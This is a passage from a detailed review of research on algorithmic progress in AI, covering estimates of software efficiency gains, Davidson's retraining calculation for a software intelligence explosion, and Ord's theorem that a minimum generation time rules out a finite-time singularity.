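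If the trend held from 2014 to 2023, models became about 22,000 times more efficient, but Ho and colleagues warn that they never observe a gain of even 10,000 times in their data. Developers also adopted new methods while their budgets were growing, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the methods from that of the larger budgets.

The study covers only pretraining. It leaves out prompting, search and better fine-tuning, so every improvement it measures required training a new base model.

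### Looking for the 22,000

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce the gain in experiments. They ran ablations on a small modern Transformer with 3.6 million weights, swapping one part at a time for its older equivalent and measuring how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss.

Most parts mattered little. The largest gain, a factor of 1.87, came from moving the normalization steps, which keep the numbers inside the network in a workable range. A better optimizer (the rule for adjusting weights during training) gave a factor of 1.67, and a better way of encoding the order of words gave 1.44. A new activation function, the formula each unit applies to its input, gave 1.17.

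Multiplying the separate gains, including the switch to the Transformer, gives 21.7, but making all the changes together gave only 7.9. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting the engine of a Model T Ford into a modern car. The car might run worse than a Model T because its other parts don't suit the old engine, so the test would exaggerate how much engines have improved.

They then added estimates from other research for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. The total came to about 76, which is 290 times too small.

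### Gains that grow with scale

The missing gains could come from inventions that help more in larger training runs. The main candidate is the Transformer. Before it appeared in 2017, many of the best language models were LSTMs, which process text one token at a time. Gundlach and colleagues trained both at a range of sizes. The part of the loss above a floor that no model can beat fell in proportion to C^(−0.067) for LSTMs and C^(−0.093) for Transformers, where C is the compute used in training.

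To match a Transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM therefore needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or C^1.39. The Transformer's advantage is the ratio of these two amounts, so it grows as C^0.39, or by a factor of about 2.4 for each tenfold increase in compute. In the experiments, the advantage rose from 7.9-fold at one level of performance to 29-fold at a better one. It reaches 352-fold when extrapolated to typical compute budgets for notable models in 2023, even for a Transformer without the later refinements.

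The other scale-dependent gain came from compute-optimal training, which means choosing how best to divide compute between a larger model and more training text. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI published a rule that a developer with 100 times more compute should make the model about 29 times larger and train it on 3.5 times as much text. Two years later, researchers at DeepMind found that both should grow about tenfold. The new rule is named after Chinchilla, the model they trained this way. The old rule wasted little compute at the small scales OpenAI had tested, but at 2023 scales, correcting it reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3.7.

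The scale-independent changes contribute another factor of 2.6, bringing the total gain between 2012 and 2023 to a factor of about 3,360. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of that gain in logarithmic terms.

These figures are extrapolated to 2023 budgets, which were about five orders of magnitude larger than those of the experiments. If the difference between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total would be anywhere from 485 to 35,860. Ho and colleagues, using historical data, estimated the Transformer's gain at 7.2, with an interval from 3.3 to 45.7. Part of the disagreement is probably due to their method, in which they modeled the Transformer as a fixed percentage reduction in loss and counted any advantage that grows over time as part of the general trend. They also tried models in which the exponents changed over the years, and these fit about equally well,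 so the historical data do not settle the question. In all of Gundlach and colleagues' checks, though, the two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the progress.

### Counting more than pretraining

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, include post-training. They use the time horizon, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. It is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. They assume that

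growth of time horizon = slope × (growth of training compute + growth of software efficiency)

Within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families, whose members differ in size but share the same methods, 1% more compute lengthens the time horizon by about 0.45%. Time horizons have grown faster than compute alone would explain, and the remainder implies that software efficiency grows by a factor of 3.5 a year (confidence interval 1.9 to 37). In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli calculates from these figures that software accounts for 46% of the growth in time horizons (range 31% to 71%).

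The equation has no delay, but Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that in reality there must be one, if only because models take time to train.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar subtraction with a broader measure, a single scale that combines 38 benchmarks and covers 179 models. Its central estimate is that software improves by a factor of 6 a year, with a range of 1 to 50. Most of the uncertainty comes from the slope, meaning how much scores rise with extra compute. With the slope from the LLaMA 2 models, the estimate is a factor of 4 a year. Extra compute raises scores less in the LLaMA 3.1 models, so software must account for more of the progress, and the estimate rises to 20. The researchers do not know why the two families differ.

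A third approach is to measure the cost of running models. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) tracked the cost of reaching a given benchmark score between April 2024 and November 2025. For the best-value models, the price fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. To isolate the effect of better software, the researchers looked at models whose weights anyone can download, since competition should keep the price of running these close to cost, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. That left a gain of about 3 times a year. The rate depended heavily on the score. On a test of graduate-level science, the overall price fell 31-fold a year for the highest band of scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest.

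### Why the estimates disagree

| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 2.7× | 1.8–6.3× |
| Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, total | Pretraining with growing budgets, 2012–2023 | 2.1× | 1.8–2.6× |
| The same, scale-independent part | Pretraining at any budget, 2012–2023 | 1.1× | none given |
| Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues | Running models, 2024–2025 | 3.2× | 1.5–6.8× |
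| Whitfill and colleagues | Pretraining and post-training, 2019–2025 | 3.5× | 1.9–37× |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Pretraining and post-training, models up to 2025 | 6× | 1–50× |

The slowest rate in the table is about 9% a year, while most of the others are above 100%. The difference is mainly due to scale. Developers got the full benefit of the Transformer if their budgets grew with the industry's, but not if they kept training small models. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that for a tiny training run of 10^16 operations, software may have improved only about 20-fold in a decade. Hardware would have improved about 32-fold in that time under Moore's law, the rule of thumb that computing power doubles every two years.

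The choice of baseline can have an equally large effect. Suppose a developer trains a series of mixture-of-experts models with the same methods but ever more compute. Their efficiency appears to rise by 63% a year when they are compared with LSTMs of the same performance, even though the gain comes from larger budgets and not from better software. If the baseline is ordinary Transformers, the models are always about twice as efficient, so there is no progress.

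The studies that include post-training give higher central estimates, as expected, but they depend on slopes from two or three model families. The older figures may also be biased upward. Gundlach and colleagues cite Parker Whitfill's argument that the link between budgets and measured efficiency may have inflated the historical total about tenfold.

Reviews from 2026 have not narrowed the range. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives a factor of about 6 a year, taken from the benchmark study, while *The Closing Window* (2026) gives a factor of 3 to 60. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still relies on a 2024 study for algorithmic efficiency.

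### Which inventions could have reached trained models

A new architecture cannot improve an existing model, because a model's weights work only in the architecture they were trained in. Developers cannot load an LSTM's weights into a Transformer, for example. The same is true of most smaller changes, such as a new activation function or a different placement of the normalization steps. Mixture-of-experts is a partial exception, because developers can convert an ordinary trained model into a mixture-of-experts model, but they must then train it further.

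Better optimizers act only during training, so they can't improve a finished model. Compute-optimal training is a rule for planning a training run. A developer who had followed the old rule could have trained the same model for longer on more text, but it would still have been larger than necessary, so it would have needed more compute to run.

A model also has to be trained on better data to benefit from it, though not always from scratch. A developer can get some of the benefit by continuing to train an existing model on better text. Gundlach and colleagues did not test datasets, but they cite a large comparison by Li and colleagues (2024), in which most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another in efficiency. Li and colleagues report a tenfold gain for their own new dataset.

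Reinforcement learning changes the weights but can start from an existing base model. It produced the reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the step to these models brought the same gain as about ten times more pretraining compute, though the models cost much more to run. At the rate Ho and colleagues estimate, progress in pretraining would have taken more than two years to bring that gain.

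Quantization and better harnesses can improve existing models without a new training run. So can FlashAttention, a faster way to carry out the Transformer's central calculation, because it gives the same result with the same weights. But FlashAttention saves time and energy without reducing the number of operations, so estimates based on training compute leave it out. They also leave out quantization of a finished model. Progress therefore looks more embodied in the record than it was, partly because researchers chose to measure training compute.

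### How much did not need a new base model?

None of the published estimates separates embodied from disembodied gains. Comparing the pretraining rate of 2.7 times a year with the two rates that include post-training, 3.5 and 6 times a year, gives a rough bound on the share of software progress that did not need a new base model. On a logarithmic scale, that share would be 22% with the 3.5 rate and 45% with the 6 rate.

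The comparison is weak because the studies cover different years and measure performance differently, and their confidence intervals allow any share from zero to more than four-fifths. Much of the share also came from reinforcement learning, which needs new weights, so the strictly disembodied part of these gains must be smaller. However, the estimates leave out some savings in running costs that would add to it.

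*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) suggests that post-training accounts for a low share of progress on many tasks. It used about 7,000 model checkpoints from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the best score a developer could expect from a given pretraining budget, using the post-training methods of the time. On four of six benchmarks, the limits fitted to earlier models also held for later ones. In mathematical reasoning, the limit kept rising. Mathematics is well suited to reinforcement learning because a program can check the answers, so the gains from post-training may have been concentrated there. But if the limits on the four benchmarks really did not rise, pretraining did not become more efficient on those tasks either, which is hard to reconcile with a three- to sixfold gain in efficiency each year.

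The price data could show more directly how much of the fall in prices came from running the same weights more cheaply, because Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues recorded each change in a model's price as a new observation. However, they report only the combined trend. Zhang, Zhang and Xu found that developers rarely change a model's price on OpenRouter after release, which suggests that most of the fall came from new models. But a company that finds a cheaper way to run a model may keep the savings instead of lowering its price.

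### Why scale dependence makes waiting more likely

The two largest gains in Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction, the Transformer and compute-optimal training, both needed large new base models. A developer could have tried the Transformer in a small run within days, but would have seen only a small part of its eventual advantage. Getting the rest required a long run on a large cluster.

The remaining factor of 2.6 did not depend on scale, but nearly all of it came from changes to the network or to the way it learns. Those changes also need training, so they count as embodied, although a small experiment would have been enough to measure their full value.

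The tasks in *TasteVal* allow 40 hours on one chip, and an experiment of that size could miss an invention like the Transformer. Gundlach and colleagues add that some methods might make small models worse and large ones better. To find such a method, AI researchers would have to test promising ideas in larger and larger runs, so part of the delay would come before the main training run.

The implications of scale dependence are less clear for a software intelligence explosion, in which the stock of chips is fixed. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that scale dependence could support an argument for or against one, depending on the rest of the model. Some of the measured progress came from applying known methods with budgets that grew about fourfold a year, and that part would stop if the budgets stopped growing. But a leading laboratory already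 has very large clusters. If its AI researchers found another invention like the Transformer, the laboratory could use it at full scale in its next training run without buying more chips.

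## Davidson's retraining calculation

AI researchers must wait for each training run to finish, however many chips their laboratory has. In a note for Forethought in March 2025, Tom Davidson estimated whether this wait would prevent a software intelligence explosion or only slow it down. He used two rough methods, and both suggest that progress would still accelerate. Retraining makes the explosion take about 20% longer under one method and about three times as long under the other.

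### Five doublings become six

Davidson measures acceleration by N, the number of times software efficiency must double before the pace of progress doubles. In the growth law, the percentage growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β), so

N = 1 / (λ − β)

A lower N means faster acceleration. Davidson's central estimate is five, but he thinks N could be as low as two or higher than ten.

This N covers only the time it takes to find improvements. If the AI also needs retraining, the whole cycle runs twice as fast only if training also takes half as long. When a discovery makes training twice as efficient, the developer can either train a better model in the same time or train an equally good one in half the time. In Davidson's calculation, the developer uses five doublings to make better models and a sixth to make training faster, so acceleration takes 20% longer. In an aggressive case where one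 doubling would have been enough, the developer needs two, so retraining slows the most extreme scenarios by the largest proportion.

The calculation usually gives too few doublings, because the extra doubling also makes later ones harder to find. Suppose that N is 3 and that AI researchers do not get in each other's way (λ = 1). Three doublings of software then provide eight times as much AI labor, while the next doubling takes four times as much research, so the pace doubles. By Davidson's rule, a fourth doubling, used to make training faster, should be enough to double the pace with retraining included. But after those four doublings there is still eight times as much labor, and the next doubling takes 6.3 times as much research, so the pace has risen by only 26%. The pace doubles after six doublings, when there is 32 times as much labor and the next doubling takes 16 times as much research.

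In general, the growth law turns N into N(1 + λ), not N + 1. An N of five becomes ten without crowding (λ = 1) and 6.5 with severe crowding (λ = 0.3), which is close to Davidson's six. His main conclusion, that progress still accelerates with retraining if it would accelerate without it, holds in either case.

### The spreadsheet model

Davidson's other method simulates what happens after a developer trains the first AI that can do all of the developer's AI research. The training run takes 100 days and 10^29 operations. Afterward, the developer uses half of the computing power that trained the model to research better methods and half to train the model further. Software efficiency initially doubles about once a month, roughly ten times as fast as in early 2025.

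Two quantities grow together. R is all the software research ever done, and E is all the effective compute that has gone into training the model, both relative to their starting values. With time in days and N = 3, the assumptions amount to

dR/dt = E / 60

dE/dt = R^1.5 / 200

In the first equation, the AI's productivity as a researcher rises in proportion to E. At its original productivity, it would need 60 days to do as much research as everyone had done before it. In the second equation, R^1.5 is the efficiency of the training methods. The original run took 100 days with all the computing power, so the same training would take 200 days with half the computing power and the original methods.

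The loop starts slowly because the new training is small compared with the 100 days of training already done. In Davidson's table, E is 1.6 after 60 days, 2.5 after 100 days and 13 after 200 days. The two equations give nearly the same values. However, he writes in the text that effective compute and productivity are 100 times higher after 200 days, which contradicts the table. In the equations, E reaches 100 at about day 285.

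Davidson compares this with a version in which every discovery helps the AI researchers immediately. The table shows how many months each version would take to reach infinity if there were no limits.

| | N = 4.3 | N = 3 | N = 2 | N = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns to software research (r) | 1.3 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
| Initial doubling time, with labor fixed | 1.4 months | 1.2 months | 1.1 months | 0.5 months |
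| Without retraining | 8 months | 5 months | 3 months | 1.3 months |
| With retraining, 100-day initial run | 27 months | 16 months | 10 months | 4.6 months |
| With retraining, 30-day initial run | 16 months | 10 months | none given | 3.2 months |

Retraining makes the intelligence explosion take 3 to 3.5 times as long if the initial training run lasts 100 days, and 2 to 2.5 times as long if it lasts 30 days. Davidson concludes that an explosion in less than ten months is unlikely unless training runs become shorter beforehand, or developers gain a lot from post-training and from running models more efficiently. His calculation leaves out both gains.

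### Checking the threefold slowdown

If growth follows the law exactly, the time to infinity without retraining is

t* = N·D / ln 2

where D is the doubling time at the initial pace. For N = 3 and D = 1.2 months, t* is 5.2 months, close to the 5 in the table. The other columns give 8.7, 3.2 and 1.1 months, which also roughly match.

The match makes the spreadsheet look slightly more accurate than it is. Davidson's D is the time that a fixed amount of labor would take to double software efficiency. Ideas get harder to find during that time, so the pace on the first day is faster than D implies. Solving the equations exactly for N = 3 gives 3.9 months without retraining and 14.9 with it, a nearly fourfold slowdown. A spreadsheet that advances in steps would tend to overstate both times because it holds the pace constant within each step.

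Davidson writes that half of the computing power goes to research in the version with retraining, and all of it in the version without. But his calculation appears to use half in both versions. He gives the same initial doubling time of 35 days for each, which is the pace that half of the computing power would produce. With all of it, the first doubling would take less than 18 days, and the comparison would mix the delay from training with the loss of half the computing power for research.

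So the threefold slowdown seems to measure the delay alone. If the version without retraining had used all the computing power for research, it would have reached infinity in about two and a half months, and the version with retraining would have taken six times as long. The sixfold figure is relevant to a laboratory that could choose between the two kinds of improvement, because it could use its training chips for research if it relied on better harnesses and more efficient inference, but would have to divide them between research and training if it relied on new weights.

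### Sudden or gradual automation

Davidson attributes the gap between 20% and threefold to what each method assumes about the period before full automation. In his count of doublings, developers shorten their training runs as progress speeds up. A run that takes 100 days at today's pace takes 10 days once progress is ten times faster. The spreadsheet starts with progress already ten times faster and a model that has just had 100 days of training, so the developer needs a long time to add much to it.

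The count of doublings therefore suits gradual automation, while the spreadsheet suits a sudden jump that developers did not prepare for. Shortening the initial run to 30 days brings their results closer, as Davidson expected. The remaining difference comes mostly from his N + 1 rule. With N = 3, the rule predicts that acceleration takes a third longer. The corrected rule turns three doublings into six, so it predicts that acceleration takes twice as long, which is what he found for the 30-day run.

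Developers' past behavior suggests that they would not shorten their runs in time, since Epoch AI estimates that training runs have grown about 1.4 times longer each year. But Epoch AI also estimates a limit to how long a run is worth making. If a new model has to be ready on a certain date, starting the run a week earlier adds a week of computing but means using methods and chips that are a week older. If the combined efficiency of methods and chips grows exponentially at a rate g, the best length for the run is 1/g. With methods improving threefold a year and chips 1.35-fold, this comes to 8.6 months.

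If software efficiency doubled every month on a fixed stock of chips, the same formula would give a training run of 44 days. The formula also halves the length of the run whenever the pace of progress doubles, which matches Davidson's assumption. A developer that wants the best possible model therefore has a reason to shorten its runs during an explosion, as Eth and Davidson argue in their longer Forethought report.

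The developer still needs time to react. Anthropic's automated share of research rose from 1% to 26% in about five months, less than the length of two consecutive three-month training runs. If the rest of the work were automated as quickly, a developer might plan a long run and find that conditions had changed by the time it finished. The spreadsheet would then be the better guide to what happened next.

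### Continuing a run or starting over

Davidson's title refers to retraining from scratch, but the AI model in his spreadsheet never restarts its training. Its original training keeps its full value, and every new method improves the rest of the training as soon as someone discovers it. This could be roughly true of a better dataset, but not of a new architecture, because the old weights would be useless in it.

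Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, made a version of the spreadsheet in which each new model has to start from scratch. Davidson mentions it in one sentence and gives no results. Davidson and Houlden (2025) say in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* that Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt a software intelligence explosion could last for more than a tenfold improvement in algorithms.

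Davidson's assumptions can be used to estimate how much longer it would take to start over. Suppose that N is 3 and the developer wants a model with four times the effective compute of the original. It can put all its computing power into research, then all of it into one training run. If it can continue training the original model, the fastest plan is 59 days of research and 59 of training. If it has to start over, the fastest plan is 69 days of research and 66 of training, which takes about 15% longer in total.

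For a model with only twice the effective compute, starting over takes 96 days instead of 65, almost 50% longer. For a tenfold gain, the difference is about 5%, because the old training would have been a small part of the total. So a developer that has to start from scratch would do better to release large improvements less often, and its AI researchers would work with old methods for longer. A fixed overhead per release has a similar effect, but here the overhead is training time.

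These plans also assume that the developer can move all its chips between research and training at will. If half the chips always do research and the other half can only train, a single fresh run could not produce the fourfold model until about day 270. With the same division of chips, the version that trains one model continuously reaches that level by day 131.

### Training runs that shrink to nothing

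Both of Davidson's methods let training become arbitrarily fast. By day 285 of the simulation, when E reaches 100, training is almost 600 times as efficient as at the start. If the developer used all its chips, it could repeat the original 100-day run in about four hours.

Training updates the weights many times, and each update depends on the one before. A method that needs fewer updates can shorten a run directly. But if a method only reduces the arithmetic in each update, the time chips spend exchanging data eventually becomes the limit. Davidson acknowledges that retraining could slow an explosion much more if developers cannot spread the work over enough chips.

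Eth and Davidson's report for Forethought relies on the same assumption. It names training time as one of the two main obstacles to a software intelligence explosion, along with the limited computing power for experiments. In its example, training efficiency rises 30-fold and the developer uses a factor of three to shorten the run and a factor of ten to improve the model. If each run takes a fraction k as long as the one before, all future runs together take

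first run / (1 − k)

If the first run takes two months, all the runs together take 20 months for k = 0.9 and 8 months for k = 0.75. In the second case, the 21st run would have to take less than five hours. If runs stop shrinking at some minimum length, their total time grows without limit as more are added. Ord thinks superexponential growth would probably also end at that point.

The formula counts only training time, so it gives a lower limit on the length of the whole explosion. Research between runs must also keep speeding up, even though the developer uses some of its gains to shorten training. Eth and Davidson accept that this may be impossible, because the gains left for better models might be too small to keep returns to research above one. They still put the probability of an explosion at 30% to 60% if the stock of chips stays fixed and society does not intervene. Using Davidson's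 results, they estimate that the need for training would multiply the time from full automation of AI research to strongly superhuman AI by one to three.

### Why a larger simulation finds almost no effect

Davidson and Houlden simulate a software intelligence explosion many times with different assumptions. They draw the initial speedup from AI research, the returns to software research, the amount of crowding and the distance to the limits of software from wide ranges. In one variant they add retraining by replacing N with N + 1. It hardly affects their results:

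| Progress within one year | Without retraining | With retraining |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | 56% | 57% |
| At least 10 years' worth | 17% | 19% |

Oddly, retraining makes the fastest outcomes slightly more likely. Some of the difference may be chance, since repeated simulations vary by about a percentage point. But retraining also makes progress slow down more gradually, because when the pace falls, the developer has time for longer training runs, which produce better models. Progress eventually slows in every simulation as software approaches its limits, and in many it slows from the start. Retraining therefore reduces the acceleration in some simulations and the deceleration in others.

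The result also depends on the initial pace of progress in the simulation. The median initial speedup is eightfold compared with 2020–2024, and the researchers say this estimate already allows for training time. If a run took three months at the earlier pace and shrank in proportion, it would take about 11 days when the explosion began. The variant therefore measures only how much further training would affect the acceleration. Most of the slowdown in Davidson's spreadsheet came from starting with a 100-day run, which this simulation excludes by assumption.

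The paper's values for N are also inconsistent. It gives five as a rough median, but its median values for returns to research (1.2) and crowding (0.3) imply 20. Adding one doubling slows acceleration by 20% if N is five, but by only 5% if N is 20. The corrected rule, N(1 + λ), would turn 20 into 26, a slowdown of 30%. Even that might have little effect on progress within a single year, because the pace would not change much in that time with an N of 20 or more. The correction would matter more in the simulations with a low N, where a few doublings are enough to double the pace.

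### A model without a training delay

By contrast, the forecasting model that Jaffe and Sherburn used to extrapolate their *TasteVal* results includes no training delay, as described in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). In that description, better software increases effective compute, and AI researchers get better at choosing and interpreting experiments as effective compute rises, without waiting for new weights.

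The key number is b, the time it takes to double AI's speedup of software research divided by the time the previous doubling took. If b is below 1, better research judgment alone makes progress accelerate. The median was 1.2 in December 2025, so each doubling took 20% longer than the last. But b was below 1 in 38% of the simulations and below 0.7 in 17%.

A training delay would matter most in the simulations with a low b. If b is 0.7 and the first doubling takes six months, the next four take 4.2, 2.9, 2.1 and 1.4 months, and infinitely many doublings would take 20 months in total. From the third doubling on, each takes less time than a three-month training run, so the AI researchers would have to improve mainly through faster training or changes to models already in use. If b is 1.2, each doubling takes longer than the last, and a three-month run fits more easily.

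The model includes growth in computing power, which Davidson's spreadsheet holds fixed, so it can produce a fast takeoff even when b is above 1. It also assumes that computing power for experiments will be the main bottleneck. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its developers, wrote that he wanted to think more about bottlenecks in work that has to happen in sequence. A training run is such work, because adding AI researchers doesn't shorten it unless they first find a faster way to train.

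## Ord's generation-time theorem

Ord proves in his August 2026 paper that if every new AI takes at least some minimum time to build, AI progress cannot reach infinity at a finite date, however large each improvement is. The proof depends on the generation time, which is the time it takes to get from an AI doing research to a better AI doing research. The continuous equations economists usually use have no generation time, which makes infinite progress by a finite date look easier to achieve than it is.

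### Growth between exponential and singular

When AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, the growth law has the form

dA/dt = k A^p

where p = 1 + λ − β. (Ord writes r for this exponent, but it is not the returns to software research.) All superexponential growth in this equation is singular, because whenever p is above 1, each doubling takes a fixed percentage less time than the one before. This is why models of this type so often produce a date. For example, Davidson and colleagues simulate an economy that automates all software research and 5% of research in other sectors, and it reaches a singularity within six years.

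To see how much of this is due to the power law, Ord replaces it with an arbitrary function, dA/dt = f(A). Gaining a small amount dA then takes a time of dA/f(A), and adding up these times gives the date of the singularity:

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), with A running from its starting value to infinity

Growth is singular if this integral is finite. For growth to be superexponential, f(A)/A only has to rise without limit.

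The function f(A) = A log A meets the second condition but not the first. Let u = log A. Then du/dt = (1/A) dA/dt = u, so u grows exponentially. A therefore grows as the exponential of an exponential, but it is finite at every date. The time for the nth doubling shrinks roughly as 1/n, as in the earlier series of 2, 1, 2/3 and 1/2 months.

Such an equation could arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each one becomes slightly more productive as the others share their results. The futurist Ray Kurzweil preferred it to a power law because he could not see how a finite world would produce infinite knowledge. But it is a narrow case, since raising the logarithm to the power 1.01 brings the singularity back, and a little crowding among researchers could make growth slower than exponential. If progress were continuous, Ord would treat the equation as a footnote.

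### Why finite steps never reach infinity

AI progress comes in steps, because someone has to finish an improvement before it can help with the next one. If A_n is the level of technology after n trips around the loop, then

A_(n+1) = A_n + f(A_n)

Suppose that f(A) = A² and A starts at 1. If A grows continuously at rate f(A), it reaches infinity at time 1. If A instead increases by f(A) at each step, it becomes 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442. This growth is superexponential, but each step adds a finite gain to a finite number, so A is still finite after any finite number of steps.

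Whether infinitely many steps can fit into a finite time depends on the generation times. Let T_n be the time the nth trip takes and ΔA_n the amount it adds to A. Ord's theorem is that growth is singular if and only if

T_1 + T_2 + T_3 + … is finite, and

ΔA_1 + ΔA_2 + ΔA_3 + … is infinite

The proof has three cases. If the times add up to infinity, only finitely many trips fit in before any given date, and finitely many finite gains cannot add up to infinity. If the gains add up to a finite number, A never exceeds its starting value plus that number, even after infinitely many trips. If the times add up to a finite number and the gains add up to infinity, infinitely many trips finish by a finite date, and by then A has passed every finite level.

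For a singularity, generation times must approach zero quickly enough that their sum is finite. If the nth generation takes 1/n years, ten generations take 2.9 years and a million take 14.4, but the total grows without limit, so there is no singularity. If the nth generation takes 1/2^n years, all of them together take one year. Generation times shrink in this second way in Solomonoff's chip example, where each doubling of computer speed halves the time to the next.

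The size of the gains matters surprisingly little. As long as infinitely many trips fit into a finite time, even adding 1 to A on each trip produces a singularity. Ord gives two examples to show how sharp the condition on time is. If the nth trip takes 1/n years, there is no singularity, even if each trip multiplies A by 2^A. Shortening the nth trip slightly, to 1/n^1.01 years, produces a singularity even if it adds only 1/n to A.

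The same pair shows that knowing a process is singular tells you little about its speed. If A starts at 1, the first process reaches a 620-digit number in about two years. By then the second has reached about 3, and its singularity is a century away.

### Why doubling time is not enough

Suppose that an AI measure, A, grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If the pattern continues, with 40% in the fourth month and so on, A is about 310 times its starting value after a year and 80 million times after two, but it never becomes infinite. This growth is superexponential because the growth rate keeps rising. Under a power law, a rising growth rate would imply a singularity.

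Its doubling time also falls toward zero, as in all superexponential growth. Doubling time cannot replace generation time in the theorem, because it depends on both how long a trip takes and how much the trip increases A. Suppose every trip takes three months and successive trips multiply A by 2, 4, 16 and 256. The doubling times are 3, 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375 months, halving each time as in Solomonoff's example. If A doubled only once at each of these rates, a singularity would arrive after six months. But later trips contain more doublings, so the four trips take a year.

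### The floor and the phases of an explosion

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. They now range from decades for a successor to the lithography machines that print chips, to months for better pretraining, to seconds for a redesigned harness. AI researchers might greatly shorten many of these times, but each probably has some minimum.

Ord thinks the shortest loops don't avoid this, because they change only a small part of what makes an AI good at research. An agent that keeps redesigning its own harness may find some improvements, but it will soon run out if the model stays the same. Such a loop could meet the theorem's condition on time and still fail the one on gains.

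The claim that generation time has a floor is a judgment, not part of the proof. Nobody has measured how short a useful pretraining run could become, and in Davidson's retraining calculation the length of the runs approaches zero.

A floor can also take effect late. Suppose each generation is 50% better than the last, the first takes six months, and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Without a floor, A reaches infinity after 60 months. If no generation can take less than one month, A still follows the same path for the first 50 months, rising almost a thousandfold. It then grows exponentially, by 50% a month, and by month 60 it is about 57,000 times its starting value.

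Ord expects an intelligence explosion to follow a similar course. Human research first produces ordinary exponential growth. As AI takes over the work, the generation time falls and growth becomes superexponential. Once the generation time stops falling, growth is exponential again, but much faster than before. Finally, A levels off near some ceiling. This assumes that each trip improves A by a constant percentage. If each trip added a constant amount, the fast phase would be linear.

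The ceiling may be lower than the highest intelligence possible. Neural networks or silicon chips may have their own limits, or AI researchers may lack the training data to learn certain skills.

### Several loops and overlapping work

The theorem describes a single loop whose trips happen one after another, but AI development has several loops. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes loops through software, chip technology and chip production. The software loop has the shortest delay because it only requires training new models, and the chip production loop has the longest because it requires new factories. Ord's conclusion still holds, because a finite number of loops, each with a minimum time per trip, can complete only finitely many trips in any finite period. But the faster loops can make each trip around the slower ones more productive. For instance, a new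 base model may give harness designers new improvements to find.

Research projects can also overlap. If a million AI researchers each spend a week on a project and finish at different times, a new result arrives every 0.6 seconds on average. The generation time is still a week if each project can use only what was available when it began.

In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) cover overlapping work by adding a delay to the growth law. Software improves continuously, but AI researchers benefit from each improvement only after a fixed delay of D months. Their labor over the next D months therefore depends only on software that already exists, so progress during those months is finite. The same argument applies to each following period of D months, which rules out a singularity whatever the returns to research are. If r is above 1, growth is still superexponential,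 and log A eventually doubles every D·ln 2/ln r months. With Chan and colleagues' values for λ and β and a three-month delay, the doubling time is 6.4 months.

The proof does not apply if some feedback is instantaneous. A better prompt can reach every instance within minutes, which is close to instantaneous. So here too, the case against a singularity depends partly on Ord's judgment that such gains run out.

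Burtsev's *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) derives the same rate by asking whether a small improvement in AI research leads to larger or smaller improvements in later development cycles. The delay does not affect whether improvements grow or shrink, but it limits how fast they can compound. Beyond a certain point, adding chips or researchers does not raise this rate, and only a shorter cycle or higher returns can. The agreement is a useful check on the mathematics, but it is not independent evidence about AI, because the two models have nearly the same structure.

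### How much a singularity matters over a finite range

Since a ceiling will stop growth in any case, what matters in practice is how long it takes to reach some high but finite level. Solving Li and colleagues' equation for different delays gives these times:

| Improvement in software efficiency | No delay | One-week delay | Three-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 9.9 months | 10.6 months | 16.4 months |
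| 100-fold | 13.9 months | 15.3 months | 26.3 months |
| 1,000-fold | 15.5 months | 17.5 months | 32.8 months |
| Infinite | 16.7 months | never | never |

Only the path with no delay is singular. A one-week delay adds just two months to the time needed to reach a thousandfold improvement, while a three-month delay adds 17 months. Over this range, the length of the delay matters much more than whether growth is singular. The specific times depend on Chan and colleagues' rough values, but other values that make progress accelerate would produce a similar table.

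One of Burtsev's simulations includes both a ceiling and a fixed delay of half a year, so singular growth is impossible. He places human-level AI halfway to the ceiling and superintelligence four-fifths of the way there. Getting from one to the other takes 72 years without feedback from AI to AI research, and less than six months with the strongest feedback he tries. The simulation shows that a takeoff can be very fast without a singularity, but it isn't a forecast, because he chose the strength of the feedback for illustration.

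Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as the compression of years of AI progress into months or less, which does not require a singularity either. In an interview with Wiblin (2026), Ord says that AI improving AI probably won't start an intelligence explosion. His theorem does not establish this. It removes the singular curve as a reason to expect an explosion, but does not determine how short the generation time could get or how much each generation could add.

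Ord acknowledges that his classification describes behavior at infinity, which no real process reaches, and he only hopes that it is also natural for finite processes. Returns above 1 today are therefore only limited evidence for a singularity, since they can change later.

### What to measure

Whether growth looks superexponential can depend on the scale used to measure it. For example, chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo rating, but Elo is a logarithmic scale, so their odds of beating a fixed opponent have risen roughly exponentially. A singularity is less sensitive to the choice of scale, because if a quantity goes to infinity at some date, so does its logarithm.

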